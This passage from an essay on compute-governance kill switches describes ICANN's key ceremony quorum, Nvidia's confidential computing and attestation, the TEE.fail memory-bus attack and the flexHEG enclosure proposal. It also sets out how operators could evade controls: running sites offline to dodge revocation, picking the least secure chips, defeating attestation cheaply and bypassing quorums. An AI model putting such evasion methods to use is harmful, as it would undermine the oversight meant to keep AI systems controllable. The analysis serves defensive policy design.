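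ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names and addresses, keeps the key in security modules at two American sites, one in Virginia and one in California. Four times a year, people gather at one of these for a ceremony at which the key signs three months' worth of material. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) sets out who must attend. (IANA is the part of ICANN's work that includes running the root of the DNS.)

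| Role | What the person controls | Minimum number at a signing |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | Runs the ceremony and holds the guard key needed, along with an officer's own key, to open a deposit box | 1 |
| Internal witness | Confirms that everyone follows the script, and accompanies staff into the inner rooms | 2 |
| Equipment safe controller | Knows the combination of the safe that holds the modules | 1 |
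| Credentials safe controller | Knows the combination of the safe that holds the deposit boxes | 1 |
| Crypto officer | Holds the key to a deposit box containing the officer's smart card | 3 of the site's 7 |
| System administrator | Looks after the equipment and the alarm codes | 1 |

That makes at least nine people. The crypto officers come from the wider technical community and must have no affiliation with ICANN or with Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. To protect their independence, ICANN did not pay them, according to its *Review of Trusted Community Representation in Root Zone DNSSEC Key Signing Ceremonies* (2014). By then, after 14 ceremonies, ICANN had not removed any community representative for a lack of integrity.

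At a signing, the safe controllers open the two safes, and each officer opens a deposit box together with the administrator. The officers check that the sealed bags holding their cards are undisturbed. Three of them put their cards into the module, one after another, to activate it. Staff load the request from Verisign, confirm that it is genuine, and have the module sign it. The officers must stay while the module is active. At the end, everyone watches the modules and cards go back into numbered, tamper-evident bags and then into the safes.

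All the officers' cards have the same PIN, 11223344, which ICANN publishes in IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025). A secret PIN would presumably add little to a system that already depends on who has the cards and who is watching, and somebody might forget it.

The officers never handle the signing key itself. *Signing the root in public* (APNIC, 2025), written by one of the community representatives, explains that ICANN's staff carry out the signing while the representatives watch. Each ceremony ends with a discussion of what to improve. After one of them, ICANN added a plastic shield to stop anyone inspecting the contacts of a memory card. A failed safe lock delayed another ceremony by two days.

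ICANN also lets outsiders inspect records of its signing ceremonies afterwards. In August 2026 its staff destroyed two old modules during a ceremony. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) includes the annotated script, footage from three cameras, the logs and a copy of the signing computer's operating system.

Restoring the key after a disaster requires a bigger quorum. ICANN keeps encrypted backups of the signing key, and seven other community representatives hold shares of the key that protects those backups. Any five of them can rebuild that protecting key. In the usual scheme of this kind, the secret is the height at which a randomly chosen curve crosses the vertical axis, and each person receives one other point on the curve. For a five-person quorum, the curve is a polynomial of degree four, so five points determine it, but four leave every possible secret equally likely. Unlike simple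 splitting, this scheme still works if two of the seven shares are lost.

IANA has made its physical standard for the modules more flexible. Its policy accepts older modules certified at level 4 of FIPS 140-2, and now also newer ones certified, or under review, at level 3 of FIPS 140-3. The change followed a supply problem. According to CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, ICANN had to retire a signing key that it generated in 2023 because the manufacturer would soon stop supporting the modules. ICANN moved to another manufacturer and generated a new key in 2024. With a level 3 module, security depends more on the safes, the cameras and the people, none of which would protect a bare module in an unguarded data centre.

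### What a conspiracy could still do

According to a crypto officer's post for the Internet Society, the ceremony's designers aimed to keep conspirators' chance of compromising the key below one in a million, assuming that 5% of participants are dishonest.

If each participant has a 5% chance of being dishonest, independently of the others, the chance that five particular people are all dishonest is 0.05⁵, or about 1 in 3.2 million. The crypto officers alone would provide less protection. Conspirators could use any three of a site's seven officers, and the chance that at least three are dishonest is about 1 in 270. It therefore matters that the conspirators would also need people in other roles.

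But one person's dishonesty may not be independent of another's. Suppose all five people work for one employer, and there is a 5% chance that it instructs them to conspire. If they all obey, the chance of a conspiracy is 5%, and appointing five more of its employees would make little difference.

ICANN's staff could bypass the crypto officers in an emergency. The cards are kept in the same facility as the modules so that the signing key remains available if the officers can't travel. The officer writing for the Internet Society explains that staff could drill open the deposit boxes, tear the bags and use the cards to activate a module. RIPE NCC (2020) mentions seismic sensors on the safe containing the module, which anyone breaking in secretly would have to disable or avoid triggering. But the system administrators, who are staff, keep the codes for programming the intrusion alarm. The module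 would receive valid cards and the correct PIN, so nothing would trigger it to erase its keys.

The officers would probably see the damage at the next ceremony. If staff conspired, the sealed bags and deposit boxes would therefore provide evidence of tampering, but possibly months after someone had misused the key.

ICANN used its emergency powers in April 2020, when the pandemic kept the officers from travelling. Its board noted in *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) that the facilities "were expressly designed to allow for staff-only ceremonies". Four community representatives sent ICANN their deposit box keys, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020). ICANN gave the keys to different members of staff, who stood in for the representatives. Only seven people were in the facility, according to ICANN's *Conducting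 a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*, and they produced nine months of signatures instead of the usual three.

When the head of IANA used a mailing list to propose a staff-only ceremony, Myasoedov (2020) replied that using the cards without the representatives present would "shatter confidence" in the whole model. ICANN tried to make up for their absence with a live broadcast, an outside auditor and a way for the representatives to raise concerns remotely.

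ICANN had good reason to go ahead, because without new signatures DNSSEC would have stopped working in July 2020, causing widespread failures. But a quorum that can stop something essential will always need a bypass for when its members are unavailable, and insiders can exploit that bypass. ICANN has kept the option open. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) includes a procedure for when crypto officers are unavailable. A group that had to approve new licences for AI chips would face the same choice between letting the chips stop and giving someone emergency powers.

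Both of ICANN's sites are in the United States. APNIC's contributor worries that the American government could block access to them and prevent the representatives from doing their job. Choosing representatives from many countries does not help much if one government can keep them out of every site.

People can also abandon shared control because it is inconvenient. Germany's new national medical records system originally used two separate services to derive the keys for patients' files, so that an attacker would have to compromise both. According to Götte's *Germany Is Rolling Out Nation-Scale Key Escrow*, the current specification requires only one. It also assumes that the security modules are perfectly secure and includes no protection in case one is compromised. The managers who handed both key components to an engineer also gave up shared control for convenience, but they did so without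 changing the rules.

### What a sensor can detect

An authorised user has no legitimate reason to cut a module's sensing conductors or freeze its memory, so the module can treat either act as evidence of an attack.

An insider can steal a key with an ordinary export request. The module's tamper sensors monitor its conductors, temperature and voltage, which are the same whether the programmer is sending the key to another bank or to a thief. A finer mesh or a more sensitive thermometer would not help, because the sensors can't measure what the programmer was supposed to be doing.

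A module could monitor for suspicious behaviour instead, such as thousands of PIN checks in a few minutes. That would catch some dishonest programmers, and a firewall in front of the module can apply similar rules. But somebody has to write those rules and be able to change them when the bank's business changes. If the organisation that sets the rules is dishonest, it can allow whatever it wants to do.

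This leaves designers with two main options. They can take away access that an insider doesn't need, as they did with maintenance engineers, so that getting it back requires a physical attack. Where that isn't possible, they can divide the access among people who don't answer to the same employer, as ICANN normally does. Tamper response supports both options because it stops people from bypassing the restrictions by opening the box.

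An AI company must be able to run its own models, so taking that access away would make the chips useless. The remaining option is to give people outside the company partial control over that access.

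## Nvidia's confidential computing: giving model weights only to a chip that proves its state

Giving outsiders partial control over a model requires a machine that can run the weights without letting the machine's owner read them. Nvidia has offered something close to this, called confidential computing, since its Hopper generation of data-centre GPUs, which includes the H100. Code runs in a hardware-isolated area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. An AI company can send encrypted weights to someone else's data centre and have a key service release the key only to machines that pass attestation.

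The system mainly suits AI companies that want to run models on hardware they don't control. In Nvidia's design for running models on a customer's premises, the model provider keeps exclusive control of the weights, while the customer controls the inputs and where the outputs go. Dell and SpaceXAI protect weights and customers' data with Nvidia's system, according to Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*. The AI company holds the key in this arrangement, which protects it from the data centre, but a kill switch might have to protect everyone else from the AI company.

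OpenAI asked for much the same thing in May 2024, in a post called *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*. It wanted weights to stay encrypted until they reached the GPU. It also wanted each GPU to have its own cryptographic identity, so that a company could encrypt weights for particular chips and only GPUs belonging to authorised parties could decrypt them. OpenAI was worried about theft, and the company that trained the model would presumably choose the authorised parties.

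### From an encrypted file to a running model

At the factory, Nvidia burns a unique private key into fuses on each chip. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, writes that Nvidia keeps the public key and destroys all other copies of the private key during manufacturing. An IBM 4758 generated its own key, but the owner of a model on Nvidia's chips has to trust that Nvidia destroyed those copies.

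When the GPU starts up, it runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed. It also blocks most of the ways the host computer could normally inspect it. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, tested this blocking on an H100 by reading every address in the region through which the host controls the chip. With confidential computing on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero. Another 1,042 locations returned values, and Gu and colleagues want Nvidia to explain what those locations are for.

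The GPU needs an Intel or AMD processor that can run a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the processor encrypts so that the administrators of the real machine can't read it. The software that operates the model runs inside this virtual machine. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on temporary session keys, using a method that lets two parties work out a shared secret over a connection that others can monitor.

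In the next step, attestation, the software in the virtual machine sends the GPU a random number, and the GPU returns a signed report containing it, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The report has 64 records, each containing a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of a piece of firmware or a setting. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the GPU's signing key up to Nvidia's root certificate, and checks with an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of them. It then fetches the fingerprints of approved firmware from another Nvidia service and compares them with those in the report. The processor supplies a separate signed report on the virtual machine's software (Asad and Grunseid, 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*).

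If the evidence is satisfactory, the key service, which Nvidia calls a Key Broker Service, sends the key into protected memory. Fortanix (2025), a data security company that sells a version of the system with Nvidia, advertises "HSM-gated key release", so an HSM guards the key until it is released. A bank's HSM would use the key internally, but here the key has to leave the HSM because the weights are used on another machine, which normally has none of the HSM's tamper sensors.

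The software in the virtual machine can now decrypt the weights. It encrypts them again with a session key before sending them to the GPU, because an attacker could eavesdrop on the connection between the processor and the GPU. The GPU decrypts them into a protected region of its memory and starts computing.

When the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets, the session keys disappear. During a reset that switches confidential mode on or off, the GPU also locks its memory until the firmware has wiped it. This stops someone from restarting the chip to read the previous user's data.

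A successful attestation shows which software is running, but not whether the software is well designed or the people who wrote it are honest. If the approved software has a command for exporting weights, the weights can leak even though the attestation report is genuine. Anthropic's white paper on confidential inference treats the environment for developing and building this software as one of the system's main components, alongside the procedure for supplying the model. The people who write the software or approve its fingerprint are in much the same position as the programmers who found ways to extract keys from banks' hardware security modules with valid commands.

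### Who can withhold the key

Several organisations could stop a machine from getting the weights, but most of them lose that power once the weights have arrived.

| Who | Before the key goes out | Once the weights are in GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| Key service | Can refuse the key or delete it | Can refuse it again after a restart |
| Nvidia | Can revoke a chip's certificate or stop vouching for a firmware version | Must wait for the next attestation |
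| Intel or AMD | Can revoke the processor's certificate | Must wait for the next attestation |
| Author of the software in the virtual machine | Can decide what the software does with the weights | Can stop the model, if the software includes a command for it |
| Data-centre operator | Can refuse to start the machine | Can cut the power |

The key service has the most direct control. In Nvidia's design for confidential virtual machines, the model provider controls both the encrypted model and its keys. The same system could be used against the provider only if someone else ran the key service, such as a regulator or a group with a quorum like ICANN's.

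Revocation may not take effect until a GPU's next attestation, so a GPU that passes on Monday can still be running the model on Tuesday, even if Nvidia revoked its certificate overnight. Nvidia (2025) recommends regular attestations in its release notes, but someone has to require them. Nvidia also planned to let sites without an internet connection check the evidence locally, and Nertney acknowledges that the revocation data at these sites may be out of date. An operator trying to avoid a shutdown would therefore probably prefer to run its site offline.

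Designers could partly solve this with software that clears the weights unless it receives fresh approval every hour. If an operator replaced it with a version that kept the weights without approval, the software's fingerprint would change and the next attestation would fail. If the operator cut the network connection, no approval would arrive and the software would clear the weights. The virtual machine would in effect enforce a licence, but this would still depend on the hardware keeping the operator out.

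Attestation doesn't prevent anyone from using a GPU for other work. In confidential mode, Nvidia's driver won't run work on the GPU until someone switches on a setting called the GPU-Ready bit. Users are supposed to attest the GPU first, but they can also switch the bit on by hand. The operator can also turn confidential mode off and run a different model. Confidential computing could therefore support a kill switch that denies a chip access to particular weights, but it does very little to stop the chip from computing.

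### A terabyte of weights and a 32-byte key

The weights of a model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up one terabyte, about 31 billion times the size of a 32-byte key.

The type of H100 that Gu and colleagues tested has 80 GB of memory, so holding the readable weights would take at least 13 chips. Asad and Grunseid measured 183 GB of usable memory on a B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, so six of those would be enough. The later Blackwell Ultra has 288 GB, according to Supermicro's *Secure AI*, which reduces the number to four. An operator would probably use more, because the chips also need room for users' conversations and other working data.

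Destroying the key is practically instantaneous, but the four chips would have to clear their weights separately.

That turns out to be quick too. VentureBeat puts the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's GB300 system, which uses Blackwell Ultra chips, at about 8 TB/s per GPU. At that speed, a chip could overwrite all 288 GB in

288 GB ÷ 8,000 GB/s = 0.036 seconds.

All four chips could do this at the same time. Nvidia's newer Rubin GPUs, with a bandwidth of about 22 TB/s, would need only 13 milliseconds for the same amount of data. Real hardware would be somewhat slower, but an intruder who has just started cutting into a case is unlikely to finish within a tenth of a second.

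Overwriting 288 GB of memory while somebody is attacking the machine is difficult, because it requires power, a functioning memory controller and something to issue the commands. Cutting the power instead, as the 4758 did with its key memory, could leave the weights recoverable for a short time.

A bank of capacitors could store enough energy for the wipe, which would take about 36 joules if the chip drew one kilowatt while clearing its memory. Someone would still have to design a circuit that reliably triggered the wipe and that the operator couldn't disconnect. Nvidia's chips can already wipe their memory, but Nvidia describes this as part of resetting the GPU or releasing memory, with no sensor in the casing to trigger it.

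False alarms would do less damage than they did to the 4758, and an operator could tolerate them quite often, because the model could be reloaded quickly. Asad and Grunseid found that encrypted transfers to a B200 run at about 10 GB/s. Six B200s, each loading a sixth of the model in parallel, would need about 17 seconds to reload it, provided that the storage were fast enough and the key service released the key again.

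### The other copies

A bank that erases the keys in one module wants its other copies of them to survive, but a kill switch for a dangerous model is meant to leave no usable copy of the model, because one surviving copy may be enough to defeat it.

According to *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), a model's weights keep changing during training and stay in a few tightly managed clusters. After release, the company copies the finished model to many machines, often in other companies' data centres, and leaves it in their memory for long periods.

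An operator running the trillion-parameter model on 100,000 Blackwell Ultra chips, with four chips to a copy, would have 25,000 readable copies. If an order to clear memory worked 99.99% of the time on each copy, the chance of clearing every copy would be 0.9999²⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 8%. Raising that chance to 99% would require a failure rate of about one in 2.5 million per copy. Both calculations assume that failures are independent, which they wouldn't be if the operator was causing them.

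The HSM approach works very well for encrypted copies in storage. If a company sends the same encrypted file to fifty sites, deleting the key makes all fifty files useless at once, as long as nobody at any site has kept the key. The harder cases are the copies that chips are using and any readable copy that never went through the key service.

At least one of those is likely to exist, because the AI company had the weights in readable form during training, unless it trained the model under confidential computing too, with someone else controlling the software. Training that way would be expensive, but perhaps not prohibitively so. Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of 10 to 13% when training on eight B200s in one server. They didn't measure traffic between servers, which they expect to be harder to protect. A frontier training run needs a huge amount of that traffic.

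The slowdown is smaller when running a finished model. Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, found that it was about 1 to 3% with the right settings, though poor settings raised it to 30 to 40%. Nvidia advertises up to 98% of normal performance. Jain and colleagues cite a slowdown of roughly 10 to 20% and write that most models run without this protection. The newer measurements suggest that speed is no longer a very good reason to go without the protection.

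Using chips from several makers creates another gap. In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, the blogger elsiejang1 points out that Anthropic uses Amazon, Google and Nvidia chips in three companies' clouds, and that OpenAI has made deals for chips with AMD and Broadcom. Google's TPUs did not support confidential computing at the time. A thief, or an operator trying to keep a copy of a model running, would choose the least secure chip or data centre.

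The company OPAQUE has proposed an open standard for tying weights to approved hardware. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reports that the standard's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips. Such a standard could make the same rules easier to apply across many sites, but it would bind only those who agreed to encrypt the weights.

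### What Blackwell and Rubin protect

Each generation of Nvidia's chips has extended the protected area.

| | Hopper | Blackwell | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection between processor and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Connections between GPUs | Unencrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Largest protected group | 8 GPUs | 8 GPUs | 72 GPUs and 36 processors |
| GPU memory | Access controls, no encryption | Sources disagree; probably no encryption on the B200 | "Protected", but Nvidia does not specify encryption |

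The number of chips that can work together matters because a large model can't fit on one. Nvidia's August 2025 release notes still limited each confidential virtual machine to a single B200, which couldn't have run the trillion-parameter model. Eight Hopper GPUs could work together, but the traffic between them was unencrypted, and eight 80 GB H100s wouldn't have had enough memory for the model. By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid were running models across eight B200s with encryption between them.

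Nvidia announced the Vera Rubin NVL72 system at the CES trade show in January 2026. Partners would start selling it in the second half of the year, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). Nvidia treats the whole rack as one protected area, which would easily hold the example model.

In October 2026, Nvidia also launched Confidential Bare Metal, which lets developers of frontier models use dedicated servers in other companies' data centres, according to the Chinese news site Sina (新浪网, 2026). Nvidia says that the AI company operates and verifies the environment itself and gains "full control of dedicated infrastructure". That is attractive to a company worried about the data centre's owner, but it makes a kill switch aimed at the AI company harder to enforce unless an outsider controls the keys.

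How a kill switch would erase model weights depends on whether the GPU's own memory is encrypted. If it were, the GPU would hold a small key for that memory, and destroying the key would make hundreds of gigabytes unreadable at once. The chip would then work much more like an HSM. If the memory holds unencrypted weights behind access controls, the chip has to overwrite them.

Sources conflict on whether the contents of GPU memory are encrypted. Jain and colleagues write that Hopper and Blackwell control access to the memory but leave its contents unencrypted, because decrypting weights every time the chip reads them would be too slow. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) states that Blackwell's B100 encrypts its memory, but doesn't measure the effect on performance because no B100 was available for testing. Asad and Grunseid also describe weights as encrypted in GPU memory, but they were measuring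 speed and assumed the security worked.

Nvidia's 2025 release notes support Jain and colleagues. They state that the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card with external memory, encrypts traffic to that memory, but they make no such claim for the B200. The difference makes sense because the B200's memory is inside the same package as the processor, where it is much harder to reach. VentureBeat reports that Rubin "encrypts every bus", but a bus is a connection between components, so this doesn't necessarily mean that Rubin encrypts what each chip stores.

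In *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), Nvidia says its confidential computing is meant to stop software attacks, attempts to reinstall old software or replay old messages, and "basic physical attacks", such as attaching a device to a connection to read the traffic. Nvidia does not aim to stop "sophisticated physical attacks" or denial of service.

As an example of a sophisticated attack, Gu and colleagues describe opening the chip's package to probe its memory. They consider this technically difficult and very likely to ruin the chip. As with the 4758's membrane, the risk of losing a chip would discourage a thief much more than an operator with thousands to spare.

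Excluding denial of service is reasonable for a cloud customer, since no chip can stop its owner from unplugging it. But the exclusion is a problem for a kill switch, because an operator that controls the network can block a message telling the GPU to stop, and Nvidia doesn't promise that such a message will get through.

Outsiders also can't easily check any of this. Gu and colleagues had to piece together how the H100 works from patents, talks, open-source drivers and their own experiments, because Nvidia has published no full specification and most of the relevant firmware is closed. IBM gave the 4758's evaluators far more information.

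Other designs are not clearly better than Nvidia's. In *SoK*, Wang, Huang and colleagues surveyed 51 designs for confidential computing on accelerators, most of them from universities. Many had no memory encryption and couldn't withstand physical attacks, and most lacked something needed for reliable attestation.

### TEE.fail and the limits of attestation

In October 2025, researchers mostly from Georgia Tech and Purdue disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on trusted execution environments (TEEs), another name for the protected areas in confidential computing. TEEs aim to keep data private even from someone who can change any of the machine's software, but this attack was physical (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, *TEE.fail*, 2026).

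SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that researchers with physical access to a server used equipment costing less than $1,000 to obtain secret keys from current Intel and AMD processors, including keys used for attestation. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, adds that the attacker must also control the server's operating system. An operator normally has both kinds of access to its own machines.

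Nvidia's system relies on the confidential virtual machine, and therefore on the Intel or AMD processor underneath it. Once the researchers had the processor's attestation keys, they could undermine the GPU's attestation without breaking into an Nvidia chip, and run AI workloads with no protection. A key service that relied on such an attestation could release the key to a machine whose owner could read everything on it.

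A university team defeated the attestation on a budget that any AI company could easily afford, which is a serious problem for any kill switch based on attestation. The 4758's casing, by comparison, withstood years of attempts by Anderson's group.

Intel said in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research doesn't change the company's earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it has no plans to provide mitigations, for the same reason.

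That leaves a gap between the companies' promises. Two months earlier, Nvidia's white paper had listed among its goals preventing devices attached to a server's memory connections from leaking data. Nvidia depends on the processor makers for that part of the protection, and they don't offer it against attacks like this one. A customer who had read only the white paper could easily have expected protection from such attacks. RAND's general guidance, *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, repeats an even stronger claim by Vaultody, a company that stores digital assets, that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access".

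Schneier doesn't accept the vendors' defence that physical attacks are out of scope, because physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Whether his objection is fair depends on the customer. A hospital renting GPUs from a large cloud company may mainly want protection from hackers and careless administrators, which confidential computing still provides. The cloud company would also risk its reputation by attacking its customers. But if the operator is the suspect, physical attacks are the main threat, and the vendors' defence leaves them out.

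### Would tamper response have helped?

Rob Stubbs, a reader of Schneier's blog, commented that a processor can't easily protect a whole server against physical attack, and that doing so would require the anti-tamper mechanisms found in HSMs. The flexHEG proposal would put similar mechanisms around AI accelerators.

A tamper-sensing enclosure around the server would have made TEE.fail considerably harder, because the attack required access to components inside the machine. If opening the case had erased the keys and cleared the memory, the attacker would have had to defeat the enclosure first, which takes more skill and money than the attack itself. The sensors would need their own battery, as the 4758's do.

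Erasing a chip's identity key would be harder, because Nvidia stores it in fuses, which keep it even without power, unlike the 4758's key memory. After a break-in, the chip would need another way to destroy or disable the key, or Nvidia would have to learn of the break-in and revoke the chip's certificate. An operator that opened the server itself would have little reason to report it.

The key service would also have to check which servers had enclosures. At present, attestation covers the chips and their software, so an attacker who could obtain valid keys from an unprotected server with the same processor might not need to open a protected one. To prevent this, the enclosure would need its own identity, and the key service would have to reject any machine that couldn't prove it was inside one.

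Data-centre staff would also trigger an erasure whenever they opened a server to replace a faulty part. The key service can send the key again, so the loss needn't be permanent, but someone independent would have to inspect the server before it went back into service. If the operator's own technicians could prevent the erasure by putting the server into a maintenance mode, an operator that wanted the weights would try that first.

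## The flexHEG proposal: a tamper-responding enclosure around AI accelerators

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would seal an AI accelerator in a secure enclosure, a casing with sensors or seals against tampering. A much smaller processor in the same enclosure would check how the operator uses the accelerator, and could stop it. The idea came from the researcher David Dalrymple, better known as davidad. ARIA, a British government research agency, then commissioned three reports on it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers the engineering.

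Nvidia's confidential computing mainly protects an AI company from the data centre's owner, whereas a flexHEG would protect other people from the company or its government. It would let them check compliance with an agreement without learning how the company builds its models, which matters for treaties between countries that don't trust each other or any common inspector.

### A processor that checks the rules

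Petrie and Aarne call the small processor a guarantee processor. In their preferred design, it sits on the only path by which data and instructions reach the accelerator, an arrangement they call an interlock. The processor encrypts whatever leaves the enclosure, so tapping the outside cables reveals nothing useful. It also controls the keys, and therefore which other accelerators can read the traffic.

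This could support both kinds of kill switch. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a flexHEG could let weights leave only in an encrypted form that only particular flexHEG devices could decrypt. The guarantee processor could also stop the accelerator from running, for instance if the operator had skipped a compulsory firmware update.

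Petrie and Aarne work out operation counting in more detail than any other rule. Suppose an agreement limits the training of any model to 10²⁶ operations. Each guarantee processor counts the operations on its own accelerator. When it sends data to another accelerator, it attaches a list of every accelerator that contributed to the data, with a count for each. The receiving processor merges this list with its own and keeps the higher count for any accelerator that appears in both.

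A single running total would be simpler, but it would count some work twice. Suppose one accelerator does 2,000 operations and passes the result to another, which does 1,000 more, bringing the total to 3,000. If the second sends its answer back and the first adds that 3,000 to its own 2,000, the total becomes 5,000, although only 3,000 operations were done. The full list for a million accelerators would take up about 30 MB, which is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators routinely exchange.

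An operator could try to reset the count by saving a half-trained model and loading it into a supposedly new training run as ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne suggest holding back outside data for about three months unless an auditor has vouched for it. Reaching ten times the limit would then take more than two years.

According to the flexHEG proposal, the most promising approach for existing machines is to replace the network interface controller, the card that connects an accelerator to the rest of the data centre. Amazon already fits its own cards in some Nvidia systems. But accelerators in the same rack also exchange data over faster links that bypass this card. The card could read the accelerator's memory to find what it had missed, but as of April 2025, Nvidia's confidential computing blocked other companies' devices from doing this. Nvidia might therefore have to change this feature,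 which protects model weights, before anyone could use the design to check whether the rules are being followed.

Outsiders must also trust the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne want its design to be open source, so that inspectors can compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. An enclosure could also contain guarantee processors from three manufacturers that run the same instructions and use a majority vote when their outputs differ, though this might give a single compromised processor more opportunity to sabotage the accelerator.

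In *flexHEG*, a talk from February 2025, Davidad cites HACMS, a project that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2013 to 2017, as evidence that people can write software with no exploitable bugs. Such software would help a lot, but a similar proof for the 4758's internal software didn't stop the leaks through its banking software. The rules are probably the equivalent weak point in a flexHEG, because a program with no bugs can still enforce a rule that fails to cover what the operator is doing. Petrie and Aarne list badly specified rules among the likely targets for attack.

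Somebody also has to be able to change the rules, and the guarantee processor would accept an update only if enough of the authorised parties had signed it. Those parties could range from the chip's owner alone to a group of governments. An enclosure can't detect a bad decision by the people who hold the signing keys, just as a bank's module couldn't distinguish an honest export of a key from a theft.

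Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper response completely separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. A flexHEG would therefore have two ways to stop an accelerator. The guarantee processor could block the accelerator on command and later let it start again, while the tamper response would act only on a physical break-in and might be irreversible. Separating them is sensible, because a remote command that permanently ruined AI chips would be very attractive to a hostile government.

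### When evidence is enough

Tamper evidence is enough only if the operator minds getting caught. Petrie and Aarne use the term "covert adversary" for someone who will cheat only if they can hide it, and they put AI companies under domestic regulation in this group. A company that cheated would have to worry about whistleblowers, so it would probably involve only a few trusted employees. But dozens of people at Volkswagen took part in the technical changes that let its cars cheat emissions tests.

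A government that has signed a treaty and wants to appear to comply is also a covert adversary, but it could assign hundreds of specialists to defeat the enclosure. It might even have helped design the enclosure and left a weakness in it.

Inspections work well against covert adversaries who need a lot of chips. If an operator has 100,000 accelerators and has tampered with 1,000 of them, inspectors who examine 300 at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one:

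1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

If the operator has tampered with only 100, the chance falls to 26%, and for a single accelerator it is 0.3%. Evidence could therefore deter a large secret training run, but it would do very little to stop someone from opening one machine to steal the weights. The calculation assumes that inspectors can see any accelerator they choose, and Petrie and Aarne warn that an operator might report a few as lost.

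A broken seal would not deter an overt adversary, such as a government that has openly abandoned a treaty, because it would only confirm what the government had already announced. The design therefore needs a tamper response that disables the accelerator before anyone can remove the rules.

A kill switch is meant to guarantee how chips will behave in the future, so it generally needs this stronger protection. But for a company in a country with working courts, good evidence of tampering may be enough, because the managers know they could go to prison and a regulator can send someone to turn off the power.

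### Three types of enclosure

Petrie and Aarne discuss enclosures that show evidence of tampering, others that respond to it, and others built around a physically unclonable function (PUF). A PUF is a circuit or casing with random manufacturing variations that a device measures to produce a key.

| | Tamper-evident | Tamper-responsive | PUF-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing method | People check seals, locks and camera footage | Sensors monitor a conducting mesh or radio waves inside the case | The device measures its own casing and derives a key from the result |
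| Speed | Depends on the next inspection | Milliseconds | Possibly seconds |
| Battery | Probably not needed | Needed to keep the sensors working without outside power | Not needed to protect the key |
| Main weakness | Too late against theft or open defiance | False alarms, and attacks that avoid the sensors | Useless for disabling a chip if the encrypted firmware leaks |

Tamper-evident enclosures are the easiest to build. Data centres usually have cameras already, and inspectors of nuclear material have long experience with seals. Some of those seals have proved beatable, but an operator would struggle to defeat seals on a large share of its accelerators unnoticed.

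Tamper-responsive enclosures can use a conducting mesh in the wall, on the same principle as the 4758's membrane. Petrie and Aarne would add sensors for temperature, radiation, lasers and abnormal voltage. They also suggest several independent sensors, each able to trigger the response, so that an attacker couldn't defeat the whole system by disabling one alarm circuit. More sensors would also cause more false alarms. If each of five sensors went off by mistake once in a thousand years, the enclosure would have a false alarm about once every two hundred years.

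Another approach, called anti-tamper radio, is to fill the case with radio waves and monitor how they reach a receiver, since a foreign object changes the pattern. *Anti Tamper Radio System Level Tamper Detection for Computing Systems* (2022) reports tests on 19-inch servers, which are about the size of the equipment a flexHEG would have to protect. The method needs no continuous membrane, which is a big advantage for a machine with air flowing through it. But Petrie and Aarne note that the detection tests had used only metal probes.

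A server's internal fans also move, as *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) mentions, and this presumably disturbs the signal. The paper's solution is to add a surface that can change how it reflects radio waves, which made the system more sensitive and more robust.

A PUF-based enclosure can respond to a break-in after the fact. Each time the device starts up, it could measure the electrical properties of a mesh in the casing and derive a key from the measurements. No two meshes are exactly alike, and the device doesn't store the key while it is off. If somebody has cut through the mesh since the last startup, the measurements change and the device derives the wrong key, so it can no longer sign attestations or decrypt its data.

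The enclosure stays protected without a battery, even after months in a warehouse. This is an advantage because batteries wear out and often limit the temperatures at which a module can work.

Once the machine is running, however, both the key and the readable weights are inside it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that regenerating the key might take seconds, which could be too slow to stop an intruder, whereas active sensors can respond in about a millisecond. A PUF-based enclosure would therefore still need active sensors while the accelerator was working. An attacker might also try to read the key from the circuits that use it. The designers could arrange the enclosure so that reaching those circuits would first require destroying the PUF.

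The bigger problem is that losing a key doesn't necessarily stop an accelerator from computing. It would do so only if the designers had encrypted something the accelerator needs to run, such as its firmware. Petrie and Aarne point out that one rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak that firmware, and a sophisticated adversary would need to get it only once to unlock all of its devices. Encrypting the settings that tune the accelerator has much the same weakness, because someone who obtained the tuning procedure could work out the settings again.

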